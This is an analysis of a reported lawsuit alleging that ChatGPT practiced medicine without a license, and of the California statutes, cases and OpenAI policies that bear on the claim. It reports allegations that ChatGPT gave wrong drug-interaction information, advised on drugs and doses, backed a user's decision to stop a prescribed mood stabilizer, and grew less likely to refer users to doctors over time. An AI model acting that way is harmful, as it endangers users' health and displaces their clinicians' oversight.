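# Rosenthal v. OpenAI: the claim that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license

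## What does David Rosenthal's lawsuit allege?

David Rosenthal's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the press reported in October 2026, is based on the claim that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT advised him on which drugs to take, their doses, and the treatment his doctor had prescribed, and that he was hospitalized as a result.

According to CBS News's *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis, lawsuit alleges*, Rosenthal's complaint alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles. No court has tested Rosenthal's version yet. The personal details come from Samanyolu Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* (2026), a Turkish-language news article that paraphrases the complaint without quoting any of the conversations.

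### From poetry to medication

According to Samanyolu Haber, Rosenthal is 39, lives in San Francisco and had earlier problems with attention deficit and depression. He began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to write poetry. He alleges that his use grew more intense and that he became dependent on the chatbot. He came to treat it as an adviser on choosing drugs, dosage and decisions about his prescribed treatment.

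Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT gave him wrong information about drug interactions and supported his decision to stop taking a prescribed mood stabilizer. (Doctors use mood stabilizers mainly to treat bipolar disorder, though the article mentions no such diagnosis.) His mental health then got worse, and he spent weeks in hospital before the end of 2025. On this account, everything from the first poem to the hospital stay happened within about seven months.

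Much depends on what "supported" means here. If Rosenthal told ChatGPT that he had decided to quit the drug and it encouraged him, OpenAI can argue that the decision was his own and that he would have stopped anyway. If ChatGPT suggested quitting, or told him how to do it, Rosenthal has a much better case that its advice changed his treatment. The word is a translation of a Turkish paraphrase of an English document, so we can't tell from it which happened, though the chat logs might show this.

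### Where information becomes treatment

The reported allegations range from giving information found in a reference book to doing what a doctor does. Anyone can look up whether two drugs interact, and a wrong answer is an error whoever gives it. Helping Rosenthal choose a drug and a dose is closer to a medical consultation. Supporting his decision to stop taking a prescribed drug is closer still, because it directly concerns a treatment already under way. That last allegation seems to be the strongest support for the claim that ChatGPT went from informing Rosenthal to treating him, although the press account does not show where his lawyers draw that line.

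Rosenthal's side also contends that ChatGPT gave its advice without a medical license or professional competence. The lack of a license matters to the claim of unlicensed practice even if everything ChatGPT told Rosenthal was correct, while the lack of competence matters to whether the advice was careless and whether it hurt him. A competent clinician would want to know why the mood stabilizer was prescribed and what happened the last time he went without it, and would probably call the prescriber. The article doesn't say whether ChatGPT asked about any of this.

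His lawyers also argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT more to increase engagement than to keep users safe, and that this is especially risky for mental health. This argument is consistent with the alleged dependence, and it could succeed even if the licensing theory fails.

### What is still unknown

Samanyolu Haber does not name any drug or give any dose. It also does not report whether Rosenthal's doctor knew that he was consulting ChatGPT or that he had stopped taking the mood stabilizer. This is a serious gap, because a doctor who knew and did nothing would complicate the question of what caused the hospital stay. The article also leaves out the filing date, the lawyers' names, any defendants besides OpenAI, and whether Rosenthal is asking the court for money, changes to ChatGPT or both.

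It does not identify the version of ChatGPT either. Based on the dates, Rosenthal may have used both GPT-4o, which was the default model in June 2025, and GPT-5, which OpenAI replaced it with that August.

TRT Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti*, from the Turkish state broadcaster, describes an unnamed user with the same complaint. Its headline is identical to Samanyolu Haber's, which suggests a shared source, so it adds little independent confirmation.

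### Where the case stands

The press reports describe a newly filed case and mention no ruling. A complaint must include at least one cause of action, a legal ground for suing with its own list of things the plaintiff must prove. In a California state court, OpenAI could first challenge those grounds with a demurrer, a request to dismiss a claim because it fails in law even if every alleged fact is true. If the judge rejected the demurrer, the claim would go forward, but Rosenthal would still have to prove the facts.

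Samanyolu Haber did not report a response from OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT offers general information and is not a substitute for a doctor. That defense would be stronger against a claim that ChatGPT posed as a doctor than against a claim that it did a doctor's work.

Rosenthal's case may be handled together with similar lawsuits. One judge in San Francisco is already handling similar California cases in a coordinated proceeding called "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to *AI in Health Care*, a note on a similar suit by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The proceeding covered 33 lawsuits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). It is unclear whether Rosenthal's is one of them.

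## What counts as practicing medicine without a license in California?

The California law that ChatGPT allegedly violated is most likely section 2052 of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code*, the state's general ban on unlicensed medicine, although the press reports of Rosenthal's complaint give no section number. A person without a valid certificate commits a crime under section 2052 by doing either of these things:

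- practicing, trying to practice, advertising or holding oneself out as practicing "any system or mode of treating the sick or afflicted"
- diagnosing, treating, operating for or prescribing for any person's physical or mental condition, from a blemish to a disease

In *Bowland v. Municipal Court* (1976), the Supreme Court of California read an older law, worded almost identically to section 2052, as two separate prohibitions. Prosecutors in Santa Cruz had charged Alice Bowland and others with practicing midwifery without a certificate. The midwives argued that a woman giving birth is not sick. The court agreed, but held that childbirth is still a "physical condition", so the ban on unlicensed treatment applied to anyone who took charge of a birth. That reading makes it hard to argue that low mood or poor concentration is too ordinary to count, since section 2052 covers mental conditions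 on the same terms as physical ones.

A person can violate Section 2052 without "holding out," which lawyers usually use to mean presenting oneself as a licensed professional. Someone can break the law by advertising a way of treating the sick, even while openly admitting to having no license, or by diagnosing or prescribing without advertising anything.

The most important certificate is the physician's, which under section 2051 allows the holder to use drugs and devices on people, to cut or pierce tissue, and to use any other method of treating diseases, injuries and other physical or mental conditions. Nurses, midwives and other professionals hold narrower certificates, and they do not violate section 2052 by doing what those certificates allow. A company can't solve the problem by applying for its own certificate, because under section 2400, quoted in the Medical Board of California's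 *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine*, corporations have "no professional rights, privileges, or powers."

A judge can impose a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in county jail, or a felony sentence, and can add the fine to either the jail term or the felony sentence. The felony sentence is normally 16 months, two years or three years in county jail, according to the default rule reproduced in a California Courts proposal to amend the sentencing law. Prosecutors can therefore charge the offense as a felony or a misdemeanor, so the Immigrant Legal Resource Center (ILRC) calls it a "wobbler" in *B&P C 2052*.

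Anyone who conspires with, aids or abets an unlicensed practitioner faces the same punishment. A person can be guilty without ever meeting a patient. The ILRC cites *People v. Perry*, a 2010 case in which the California Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who owned a medical marijuana practice but did not treat its patients. The court did not publish that opinion, so lawyers generally can't rely on it as precedent. Aiding and abetting requires someone else to do the practicing, which could be a problem for a theory that the practitioner is software.

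### Diagnosing, treating and prescribing

The legislature defined diagnosis very broadly in *Business and Professions Code section 2038*. The term includes any attempt, "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever," to find out whether a person has a physical or mental disorder. It also includes taking someone's blood pressure, and using a machine to make a diagnosis and then telling the person a conclusion about their condition. The only machines excluded are those that measure height or weight.

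Lawmakers chose to define diagnosis this broadly. Courts had earlier defined it as recognizing a disease from its symptoms, and the California Attorney General explained in a legal opinion that lawmakers added to that meaning in 1951. Because the definition now covers attempts to diagnose, a person who asks about symptoms to work out what is wrong seems to be diagnosing even if they reach the wrong answer or none at all.

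The most useful definitions of treating and prescribing come from judges. Judge Huls's opinion in *People v. Cantor* (1961), the case of a Los Angeles hypnotist, collected several of them. A 1916 decision described treatment as applying "some supposed curative agency to the person seeking relief." A 1926 decision defined prescribing as laying something down "authoritatively as a guide, direction or rule." Under that definition, a person can prescribe without writing a formal prescription. "Take 20 milligrams each morning" easily fits, but a list of drugs that doctors use for depression does not, because it leaves the choice open.

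Each of these acts is enough by itself. *People v. Cantor* relied on a 1923 ruling that the legislature meant the law to cover people who diagnose without treating and people who treat or prescribe without diagnosing. An adviser can break the law by telling someone what to take for a disease, even without naming the disease.

### How much can talk alone amount to?

In the best-known California cases, the unlicensed healers did more than talk. They also massaged people, examined them or delivered babies. But judges treated much of what the healers said as part of the offense, and in one case they upheld an order that specifically barred advice about medication.

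Isadore Cantor, the hypnotist, came closest to practicing by conversation. When a woman told him by telephone that she was terribly nervous and had a great pain in the back of her head, he said it was a tension headache and promised to cure her. At his office he called it a migraine, put his hand on her head, told her to relax and gave her typed instructions for hypnotizing herself. Another woman wanted to lose weight. He gave her a doughnut but no medicine, and told her that he was not a doctor.

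The court upheld Cantor's conviction on two counts. It held that the evidence of diagnosing and the evidence of treating were each enough, and two of the three judges thought the same of his advertising. His statement that he was not a doctor was no defense, because a person who violates the licensing law can't undo the violation by disclaiming the title. The telephone call is the most interesting evidence for cases about advice, since Cantor named a condition from only the caller's description. But the judges considered all the evidence together and did not rule that the call alone would have been enough. Their opinion also carries less weight than one from the Court of Appeal, because they sat on an appellate panel of the trial court.

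The California Court of Appeal considered advice about medication in *Board of Medical Quality Assurance v. Andrews* (1989). Arthur Andrews was the president of the Religious School of Natural Hygiene, which ran a "health sanctuary" near Hollister, and he supervised long water-only fasts. Roberta Pressman came to him with acne, menstrual problems, allergies and other complaints. He told her to stop taking her medication for the acne and menstrual pain and to fast. She fasted for 46 days, and by the end she weighed 95 pounds and could not stand. Doctors later attributed her neurological damage to a lack of vitamins. Another of his clients died in hospital after a fast.

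The trial judge found that Andrews had practiced medicine in several ways, including physical acts such as examining people with a stethoscope and speech such as "giving advice and counsel on the taking of medications and on fasting". The judge ordered Andrews and his school to stop, and the order listed advice about the use of medications as a separate forbidden activity. The California Court of Appeal upheld the findings and the order.

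This is the best precedent here for someone in Rosenthal's position, but Andrews did not dispute on appeal that he had practiced medicine. He argued mainly that his religion exempted him. The appeal judges wrote that there was "no question" about the finding and noted that the concept of practicing medicine is "very broad", but nobody had asked them to decide whether advice about medication would have been enough without the stethoscope. A defendant could argue that they left that question undecided.

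The judges also rejected a suggestion that Andrews could have limited his school to consenting adults who signed a disclosure form. They reasoned that patients may refuse medical treatment, but their consent does not permit anyone to practice without a license.

The Supreme Court of California's decision in *People v. Burroughs* (1984) gives some further support for counting words as treatment. Lee Swatsenbarg, who had terminal leukemia, went to a self-described healer named Burroughs, who put him on a 30-day program of special lemonade, colored lights and massage. Swatsenbarg had to avoid his doctor during the program. When he got worse, Burroughs told him that everything was going to plan and persuaded him to postpone a bone marrow test. Swatsenbarg died of an abdominal hemorrhage, probably caused by the massages.

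The jury convicted Burroughs of felony unlicensed practice, of illegally selling a cancer cure, and of murder. The murder conviction depended on a rule that a death caused during an inherently dangerous felony can be murder without any intent to kill. The court threw out that conviction, reasoning that unlicensed treatment can be quite harmless, as when a person with a common cold receives "an admonition to rest in bed and drink fluids." It upheld the other two convictions. The justices therefore assumed that spoken advice can be treatment, but they were only illustrating a point about murder, so later courts don't have to follow that assumption.

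### Where ordinary advice ends

If treatment included telling someone with a cold to stay in bed, most parents would have committed a crime. The midwives in *Bowland* similarly argued that the law was so vague that it might apply to a library with a medical textbook, to someone who tells a friend he sounds as if he has a cold, or to anyone who recommends aspirin and orange juice.

The court concluded that the legislature meant the law to cover only people "actually purporting to practice the 'healing arts.'" The law already exempted emergency help, prayer and "the domestic administration of family remedies". The justices thought informal advice between friends about vitamins or an ocean cruise was much like sharing a family remedy, as was a husband's encouragement and massage during labor. They considered a midwife different because people consult her for her expertise. She recognizes problems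 as they develop and takes responsibility for the delivery.

Whether someone claims expertise therefore matters a great deal. The justices wrote that the state has a strong interest in protecting people from those who "claim some expertise in the healing arts" but have no certificate. It's less clear what counts as a claim. Andrews said that he had extensive training in anatomy and medicine, and Cantor boasted that he had no failures, so neither case tested the limit. Someone who never boasts but answers medical questions confidently and in detail all day might be claiming expertise by conduct. The phrase "purporting to practice" leaves room for that argument and for the reply that a claim has to be more explicit.

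The court found the wording clear enough for midwives who had offered skilled help with births. It said the wording might need to be more precise if free speech rights were at stake.

### Why the state requires a license

The court explained in *Bowland* that patients, including pregnant women, have to rely on healers whose competence they can't check themselves. The state therefore verifies healers' qualifications in advance, which is why practicing without a license is an offense in itself.

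The midwives replied that an unlicensed attendant may be safer than no attendant. The justices did not deny this, but held that the state may regulate assistance at childbirth without also banning unassisted childbirth, and that arguments about the safety of home births should be made to the legislature. The same answer would apply to any healer who argues that clients would otherwise have gone without care.

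The felony section that applied to Burroughs also covered unlicensed treatment that created a risk of serious mental illness. The Supreme Court of California gave the example of an unlicensed person who tries to treat someone with delusions of grandeur. The court thought this might not endanger the patient's life, but treatment without expertise could leave the patient needing "more serious psychiatric attention."

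### The exemption for alternative practitioners

Consent and disclosure count for more today than when Andrews lost his appeal. Senator John Burton's *SB 577* (2002) added sections 2053.5 and 2053.6 to the code, which protect people such as herbalists and homeopaths from prosecution under section 2052 if they follow certain rules. According to the findings in *Full text of former SB577, which became California Law in 2003*, a copy on a hypnotherapy website, lawmakers believed that such nonmedical services pose no known risk to health and that "technical violations" of the licensing law did not justify restricting them.

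The disclosure rules are strict. Before providing any service, the practitioner must give the client a written statement in plain language. It has to explain:

- that the practitioner is not a licensed physician
- that the state does not license the services, and that they are alternative or complementary to those it does license
- what the services are, and the theory behind them
- the practitioner's education, training and experience

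The client must acknowledge the statement in writing, and the practitioner must keep the acknowledgment for three years. The practitioner's advertisements must also mention the lack of a license. Cantor's passing remark that he was not a doctor would fall far short of these requirements.

Even with all the paperwork in order, a practitioner loses the exemption by performing surgery, implying that he or she is a physician, or willfully diagnosing and treating someone in a way that creates a risk of great bodily harm or serious physical or mental illness. The practitioner also may not prescribe or administer prescription drugs or controlled substances, or recommend that a client stop taking one that a licensed practitioner prescribed.

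That last limit closely matches Rosenthal's allegation about the mood stabilizer, if ChatGPT's support amounted to a recommendation. But losing the exemption only removes a defense, and a prosecutor would still have to prove diagnosis, treatment or another act that section 2052 forbids. The limit is still good evidence of lawmakers' views, because they chose not to exempt advice to quit a prescribed drug when they relaxed the law for people who were honest about having no license. Andrews would probably lose again today, since according to the evidence he gave some of his clients that advice.

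### Payment, harm and intent

Payment is not necessary. Section 2038 covers diagnosis "whether gratuitous or not", and the California Court of Appeal reached the same result for treatment in *Northrup v. Superior Court* (1987). The birth attendants in that case did not advertise or take money, but the court still found that they had treated a physical condition, because they helped deliver the babies, cut the umbilical cords and cared for the mothers throughout labor. It also held that their religion exempted them. The judges in *Andrews* rejected that exemption two years later, but this did not affect the point about payment.

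The state also doesn't have to prove that anyone got hurt. One of Cantor's two clients worked for the state medical board and was gathering evidence against him, and the court was willing to count treatment of an "even feigned" ailment. Injuries do make enforcement more likely, and the harm to the fasters featured heavily in the case against Andrews. Rosenthal, by contrast, is suing privately over an injury and would have to prove that the advice caused it.

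It is harder to say what intent the crime requires, but section 2052 does not require an intent to deceive or harm anyone. In *Burroughs*, the court upheld the healer's conviction for unlicensed practice even though, as far as it could tell, he had only tried to heal Swatsenbarg and earn a fee. The ILRC describes the crime as a regulatory offense, which depends more on breaking a protective rule than on a wicked purpose.

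So good intentions are not a defense, but these sources do not settle what state of mind, if any, a prosecutor must prove. The justices remarked that Burroughs "was or should have been aware" that treating Swatsenbarg was a crime, which suggests that ignorance of the law would not have helped him. But he clearly meant to give the massages and the lemonade, and Cantor and Andrews meant to give their advice. None of them could have claimed that nobody decided to give the treatment, so the courts never had to consider that defense.

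### Who enforces the law?

Public officials normally enforce section 2052. The Medical Board of California's *Consumers* describes the board's job as protecting patients through licensing and through "vigorous, objective enforcement" of the Medical Practice Act, the chapter that contains section 2052. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 2220* (2023), the board may act against anyone who violates the chapter, including people who are not doctors.

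The board has milder options than a criminal case. A 1994 regulation (California Code of Regulations, title 16, section 1364.13) allows its officials to issue a citation ordering an unlicensed person to stop, and to add a fine where appropriate. The board can also go to court for an injunction. Its predecessor did so against Andrews, with lawyers from the Attorney General's office, and recovered the cost of an investigation begun in 1983. Prosecutors, who may be local, bring criminal charges. The Los Angeles city attorney handled the case against Cantor.

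Much of this work has little to do with advice. The Medical Board of California has warned, for example, about unlicensed people who offer cheap Botox and collagen injections. An injection is easy to recognize as a medical procedure, but in a case about advice, investigators may have to work out what someone said and how the patient understood it.

Section 2052 leaves other legal remedies available, but its text does not give an injured patient a right to sue. Rosenthal therefore needs a separate cause of action to rely on the licensing law in his case.

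## Can a chatbot's advice on drugs and doses be medical practice?

A chatbot's advice on drugs and doses can probably be medical practice if it is tailored to one person's condition and tells that person what to take. Section 2052's ban on treating and prescribing does not depend on how the adviser arrived at the advice, and judges have read the ban broadly. But the leading California cases all involved human healers. To apply the law to ChatGPT, a court would have to find that OpenAI was the one practicing medicine, and that software can practice it without a doctor's judgment and without posing as a doctor.

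### Four replies about one drug

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he takes a certain prescription drug and dislikes how it makes him feel. Here are four fictional replies, none of them from Rosenthal's conversations:

1. The label warns that this drug can cause drowsiness and that alcohol makes it worse.
2. People who stop this drug suddenly can relapse, so talk to your prescriber before you stop.
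3. You've taken it for eight months and feel foggy every morning, so take three quarters of your dose for two weeks, then half for two weeks, and go slower if the shaking comes back.
4. Skip tomorrow's morning tablet and take only the evening one from now on.

Repeating the drug's label is not medical practice on any plausible reading, because the same words come with every bottle. The warning about stopping the drug is advice, but everyone who takes it should hear that warning, and it leaves the decision to the prescriber.

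ChatGPT arguably begins practicing medicine when it gives the man a tapering schedule. It uses his symptoms and history to choose a course and sets it out for him to follow, which is close to the 1926 definition of prescribing. The schedule also includes instructions for responding if a symptom returns, much like those a doctor would give at a follow-up visit.

Other plaintiffs put the boundary of medical practice in about the same place. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine when it designed a tapering schedule for her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A complaint over an overdose makes the same claim about dosing recommendations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

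The instruction to skip a tablet is a prescription even though it includes nothing about the man, just as a doctor who changes a patient's dose without explaining why has still changed it.

Using a patient's personal details is also not enough to make a reply medical practice. A pharmacy website's interaction checker takes a customer's list of drugs and returns a warning that applies to him. Few people would call that medical practice, because the website reports a known fact about two drugs and does not choose a treatment. A better test is how much the reply leaves for the patient and his doctor to decide. The label warning leaves them the whole decision, so it is further from medical practice than the tapering schedule, which leaves the man only the choice of whether to follow it.

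Small changes in wording can move a reply across this line. ChatGPT would be describing what doctors do if it wrote that they often reduce the drug over four weeks or more, but it would be telling him what to do if it added "start on Monday with three quarters of a tablet". OpenAI could argue that such a fine distinction gives no fair warning of what the law forbids, which matters because section 2052 is a criminal law. Rosenthal's lawyers could reply that receptionists in doctors' offices make the same distinction every day.

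A court would also need to read more than one message. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on a user's past conversations, according to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed for Scott Winters, a Florida man with a similar case against OpenAI. A short reply in October about a dose could therefore rest on symptoms the user described in July. The reply would look like general information in a screenshot, even though ChatGPT had tailored it to the user.

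Rosenthal's allegations about drug choice and dosage belong in the same category as the schedule and the skipped tablet if ChatGPT named a drug or an amount for him to take. The allegation that ChatGPT supported his decision to stop the mood stabilizer is harder to classify, because support could mean sympathy ("I can see why you want to stop") or a recommendation that is based on his symptoms and contradicts his doctor's plan ("With side effects like yours, stopping makes sense").

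### Who is practicing, the model or the company?

Section 2052 applies to a "person", and ChatGPT is not one, so it cannot be sued, fined or jailed. If the model alone was practicing, there was no crime for OpenAI to aid. Rosenthal's theory therefore works best if OpenAI itself practiced medicine by means of ChatGPT. In Winters's case, Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI did so through ChatGPT's outputs.

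California bars corporations from practicing medicine, and *Business and Professions Code section 2400* also applies the bar to "other artificial legal entities", meaning organizations, not artificial intelligence. As an exception, charitable institutions, foundations and clinics may employ licensed staff on a salary if the regulator approves and patients pay nothing for the professional services, but a licensed human must still provide the care. Nobody has reported that a licensed professional reviewed what ChatGPT told Rosenthal.

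OpenAI would have a weak argument if it used section 2400 to claim that a company with no power to practice medicine cannot have practiced it. A man without a driver's license has no right to drive, but he can still drive, and doing so is illegal because he has no license.

OpenAI has a better argument about the wording of section 2052, which says only "person". California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 2242.1* (2023), which restricts internet prescribing, applies to any "person or entity", so OpenAI could argue that lawmakers name entities when they want to include them. But laws often use "person" to include corporations, and in *Andrews* the judge ordered both the fasting school and its president to stop practicing medicine. A court would probably treat OpenAI the same way.

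The harder question is whether OpenAI or Rosenthal was using ChatGPT. With a home blood pressure cuff, the customer takes the reading rather than the manufacturer, and people may treat themselves without a license. OpenAI could describe ChatGPT as a similar tool, which Rosenthal used to make his own decisions.

The comparison with the cuff is imperfect because OpenAI, unlike a company that simply sells a device, runs the model, generates each reply, stores the conversations and can change how ChatGPT behaves at any time. OpenAI is more like a clinic that lets visitors consult a diagnostic machine at its front desk. If a court accepts this comparison, it matters much less that ChatGPT is not a person, since the clinic is responsible for the machine's advice.

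### How much does AB 316 help?

In California, when a plaintiff alleges that artificial intelligence caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, found no case in which this defense had succeeded. Its main example was Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. The committee also quoted the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warned that treating AI as a legal person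 could let the companies that profit from it escape liability.

The Air Canada decision supports the idea that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. But it does not bind a California court, and the case concerned a chatbot's description of the airline's own fares. The tribunal did not have to decide whether anyone had practiced a profession.

AB 316 prevents OpenAI from telling a jury that ChatGPT acted on its own and put Rosenthal in hospital. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, which two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried the bill would keep out. OpenAI can still argue that Rosenthal would have stopped taking the drug anyway, or that he was partly to blame.

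AB 316 also does not decide who practiced medicine. The committee noted that plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claims. Under AB 316, OpenAI could accept full responsibility for ChatGPT's replies and still argue that they were information, so nobody practiced medicine. But it probably can't agree that the replies were medical practice and then blame the model for them.

It is also unclear whether the law applies to Rosenthal's case, because he alleges that he was harmed in 2025, before it took effect, but he sued afterward. The law governs what a defendant may argue in court. California courts generally apply new rules about how trials work to any later trial, but they are reluctant to apply new rules that change the legal consequences of past conduct. OpenAI could argue that losing a defense changes those consequences. Winning that argument might help it little, since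 the committee knew of nobody who had used the defense successfully.

### Does practicing medicine require judgment?

OpenAI could argue that medicine is the exercise of trained judgment, and that nobody exercised judgment about Rosenthal because no employee read his questions or chose his dose. A book of dosing tables does not practice medicine, however accurate, and OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to a more flexible version of such a book. It could add that software does not purport to do anything, and so falls outside the law, which the court in *Bowland* limited to those "purporting to practice" the healing arts.

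Rosenthal's lawyers could answer that section 2052 bans acts, regardless of the thinking behind them. A man who chose his neighbors' doses by rolling dice would be using no medical judgment, but he would still be prescribing. His lack of judgment would make his conduct worse, because licensing is meant to protect patients from incompetent advisers.

The dice example is an imperfect analogy because the man at least decides to hand each neighbor a number. People at OpenAI made more general decisions, to train a model that answers questions about drugs and to offer it to the public. It is unsettled whether such decisions satisfy whatever state of mind section 2052 requires.

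A closer comparison might be a company that mails customers computer-written dosing plans that no employee reads. A court seems unlikely to excuse that company just because it automated the work. However, the company set out to sell dosing plans, while OpenAI can say it set out to provide information. The dispute may therefore depend on what OpenAI meant ChatGPT to do and what it knew ChatGPT was doing.

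A surgeon who operates without a license breaks the law regardless of skill, so the court does not have to decide whether ChatGPT understands medicine.

### Is doing a doctor's work enough?

On the wording of section 2052 it is, so Rosenthal does not need a conversation in which ChatGPT claimed to be a doctor.

The difficulty again comes from *Bowland*, where the court protected informal advice between friends. OpenAI could say that everyone knows ChatGPT is a computer program, so its answers are like those of a well-read friend. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who advises on AI, says in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their lawyer or doctor.

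Nobody in *Bowland* suggested that the mothers mistook the midwives for doctors. In the court's view, people consult a midwife for her skill. Many people ask ChatGPT about drugs because they likewise expect it to know more than they do. Unlike a friend who recommends vitamins, ChatGPT answers questions from strangers all day in clinical language, and that scale supports the argument that it claims expertise by conduct.

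OpenAI could also cite AB 489, which bars AI products from implying that a licensed human is giving the advice. It could argue that lawmakers would not have needed this law if the advice itself were already illegal. But AB 489 and the ban on unlicensed practice can coexist, because a chatbot could pose as a nurse or treat someone without doing both.

### What must a prescriber do before changing a drug?

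Under section 2242 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, a licensed prescriber commits unprofessional conduct by prescribing, dispensing or furnishing "dangerous drugs" without an appropriate prior examination and a medical indication, meaning a medical reason to use the drug in that patient. Dangerous drugs are, roughly, those available only by prescription.

The examination can be done remotely and without live contact, through a questionnaire or self-screening tool, as long as the prescriber meets the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful professional would do in the same situation. This makes it harder for Rosenthal to argue that ChatGPT's advice was improper simply because ChatGPT never saw him. It also weakens any argument by OpenAI that an exchange of text can't be medicine, since California already accepts one as a medical examination.

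The questionnaire cannot replace the licensed person who decides whether it is enough. In *Internet Prescribing*, the Medical Board of California warns consumers that a doctor should prescribe drugs only after examining the patient and diagnosing the cause of the problem. A careful doctor who found the answers incomplete would ask more questions, order tests or refuse to prescribe. For example, the safe and toxic amounts of lithium, a common mood stabilizer, are close together, so doctors check the level in the patient's blood. ChatGPT can interpret a test result that a user types in, but it cannot order the test or make sure that anyone follows up.

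Section 2242 probably does not apply to OpenAI directly, because unprofessional conduct is a ground for disciplining license holders. The section also covers supplying drugs and does not mention stopping them, so it fits Rosenthal's allegations about drug choice and dosage better than the one about the mood stabilizer. Section 2242.1 applies to unlicensed entities, with a fine or civil penalty of up to $25,000 per occurrence. But it covers prescribing or supplying drugs on the internet "for delivery" to someone in California, and nobody has reported that ChatGPT arranged a delivery to Rosenthal.

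OpenAI could use these sections to argue for a narrower meaning of "prescribe". Both use the word alongside "dispense" and "furnish", which suggests that it means an order for supplying a drug to a patient. ChatGPT can't write an order that a pharmacist will fill. The argument has some force, but section 2052 separately bans treating, and a person can treat someone by changing how they take pills they already have.

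### Is ChatGPT "no substitute" for care?

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to Winters's case by saying that ChatGPT is not designed to stand in for a healthcare provider, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

That could mean that ChatGPT does not do what a doctor does. The chat logs would show whether this was true for Rosenthal. It could also mean that people should not rely on ChatGPT as they would on a doctor. The second meaning would be a poor defense to a claim of unlicensed practice, since a disclaimer did not protect Cantor and consent would not have protected Andrews. It would be more useful in a dispute over how much of the harm was Rosenthal's own fault.

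Disclaimers also do little to turn a personal dosing schedule into general information, because the same label appears with every answer, whether the question is about geography or lithium. Tech Justice Law quotes a short one telling users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Winters alleges that ChatGPT's advice to see a doctor became rarer as his conversations grew longer.

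The law firm ArentFox Schiff thinks that such fading raises a problem of informed consent, a doctor's duty to explain the risks of a treatment before the patient agrees to it. OpenAI would presumably reply that it had no patient, which brings the dispute back to whether it was practicing medicine.

#### The usage policies

From October 29, 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* for customers banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, which OpenAI denied. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on medical AI, said that ChatGPT was never meant to replace expert advice but could still help people understand complex medical topics, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays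 the same*.

OpenAI wrote a rule against tailored medical advice while saying that ChatGPT's behavior had not changed. The law firm Baker Donelson concluded in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask for medical advice, and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability.

The current wording of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, 2026, prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a license, unless a professional is involved. Customers also may not claim or imply that the AI has professional credentials. A man who asks ChatGPT about his own dose no longer seems to break the rule on tailored advice, because he is not offering a tool to anyone. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the company's summary of the changes, does not mention this one.

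Rosenthal's lawyers could ask why OpenAI's policies forbid other companies to offer the kind of tool that ChatGPT allegedly was for him. The rule also makes it awkward for OpenAI to argue that software cannot give advice that requires a license. OpenAI could reasonably reply that companies often write contracts stricter than the law to avoid disputes. A breach of its policies would not prove a breach of section 2052.

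The October 2025 wording applied to at most the last part of the period Rosenthal describes, which limits how much either side can rely on it. According to Tech Justice Law, the earlier policies prohibited using ChatGPT to give medical advice to others. That rule would not have covered someone asking about himself, so OpenAI would have trouble using it to show that Rosenthal misused the product.

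#### The rules for medical answers

OpenAI has also published the *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave and is more relevant to what ChatGPT told Rosenthal. An edition from early 2025, before Rosenthal started using ChatGPT, included a rule called "Provide information without giving regulated advice". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this as a developer-level rule, which means a business building on the model could change it but an ordinary user could not, so Rosenthal could not have waived it just by asking for a dose.

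The rule separates information from regulated advice, much as the four fictional replies do. If ChatGPT gave Rosenthal a personal dosing plan, it probably did what OpenAI had publicly said it should not do. His lawyers could use this to show that OpenAI foresaw the risk.

The same rule also gives OpenAI one of its better defenses. A company that tried and failed to keep its model out of medicine seems careless, but it doesn't seem to have set up an unlicensed practice. The reply is that good intentions did not protect Burroughs, but he meant to give the treatment, while OpenAI could say that it had instructed its model not to. This defense is fairly strong if the chats show only an occasional lapse, and weaker if ChatGPT gave dosing advice routinely and OpenAI knew.

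#### The health product

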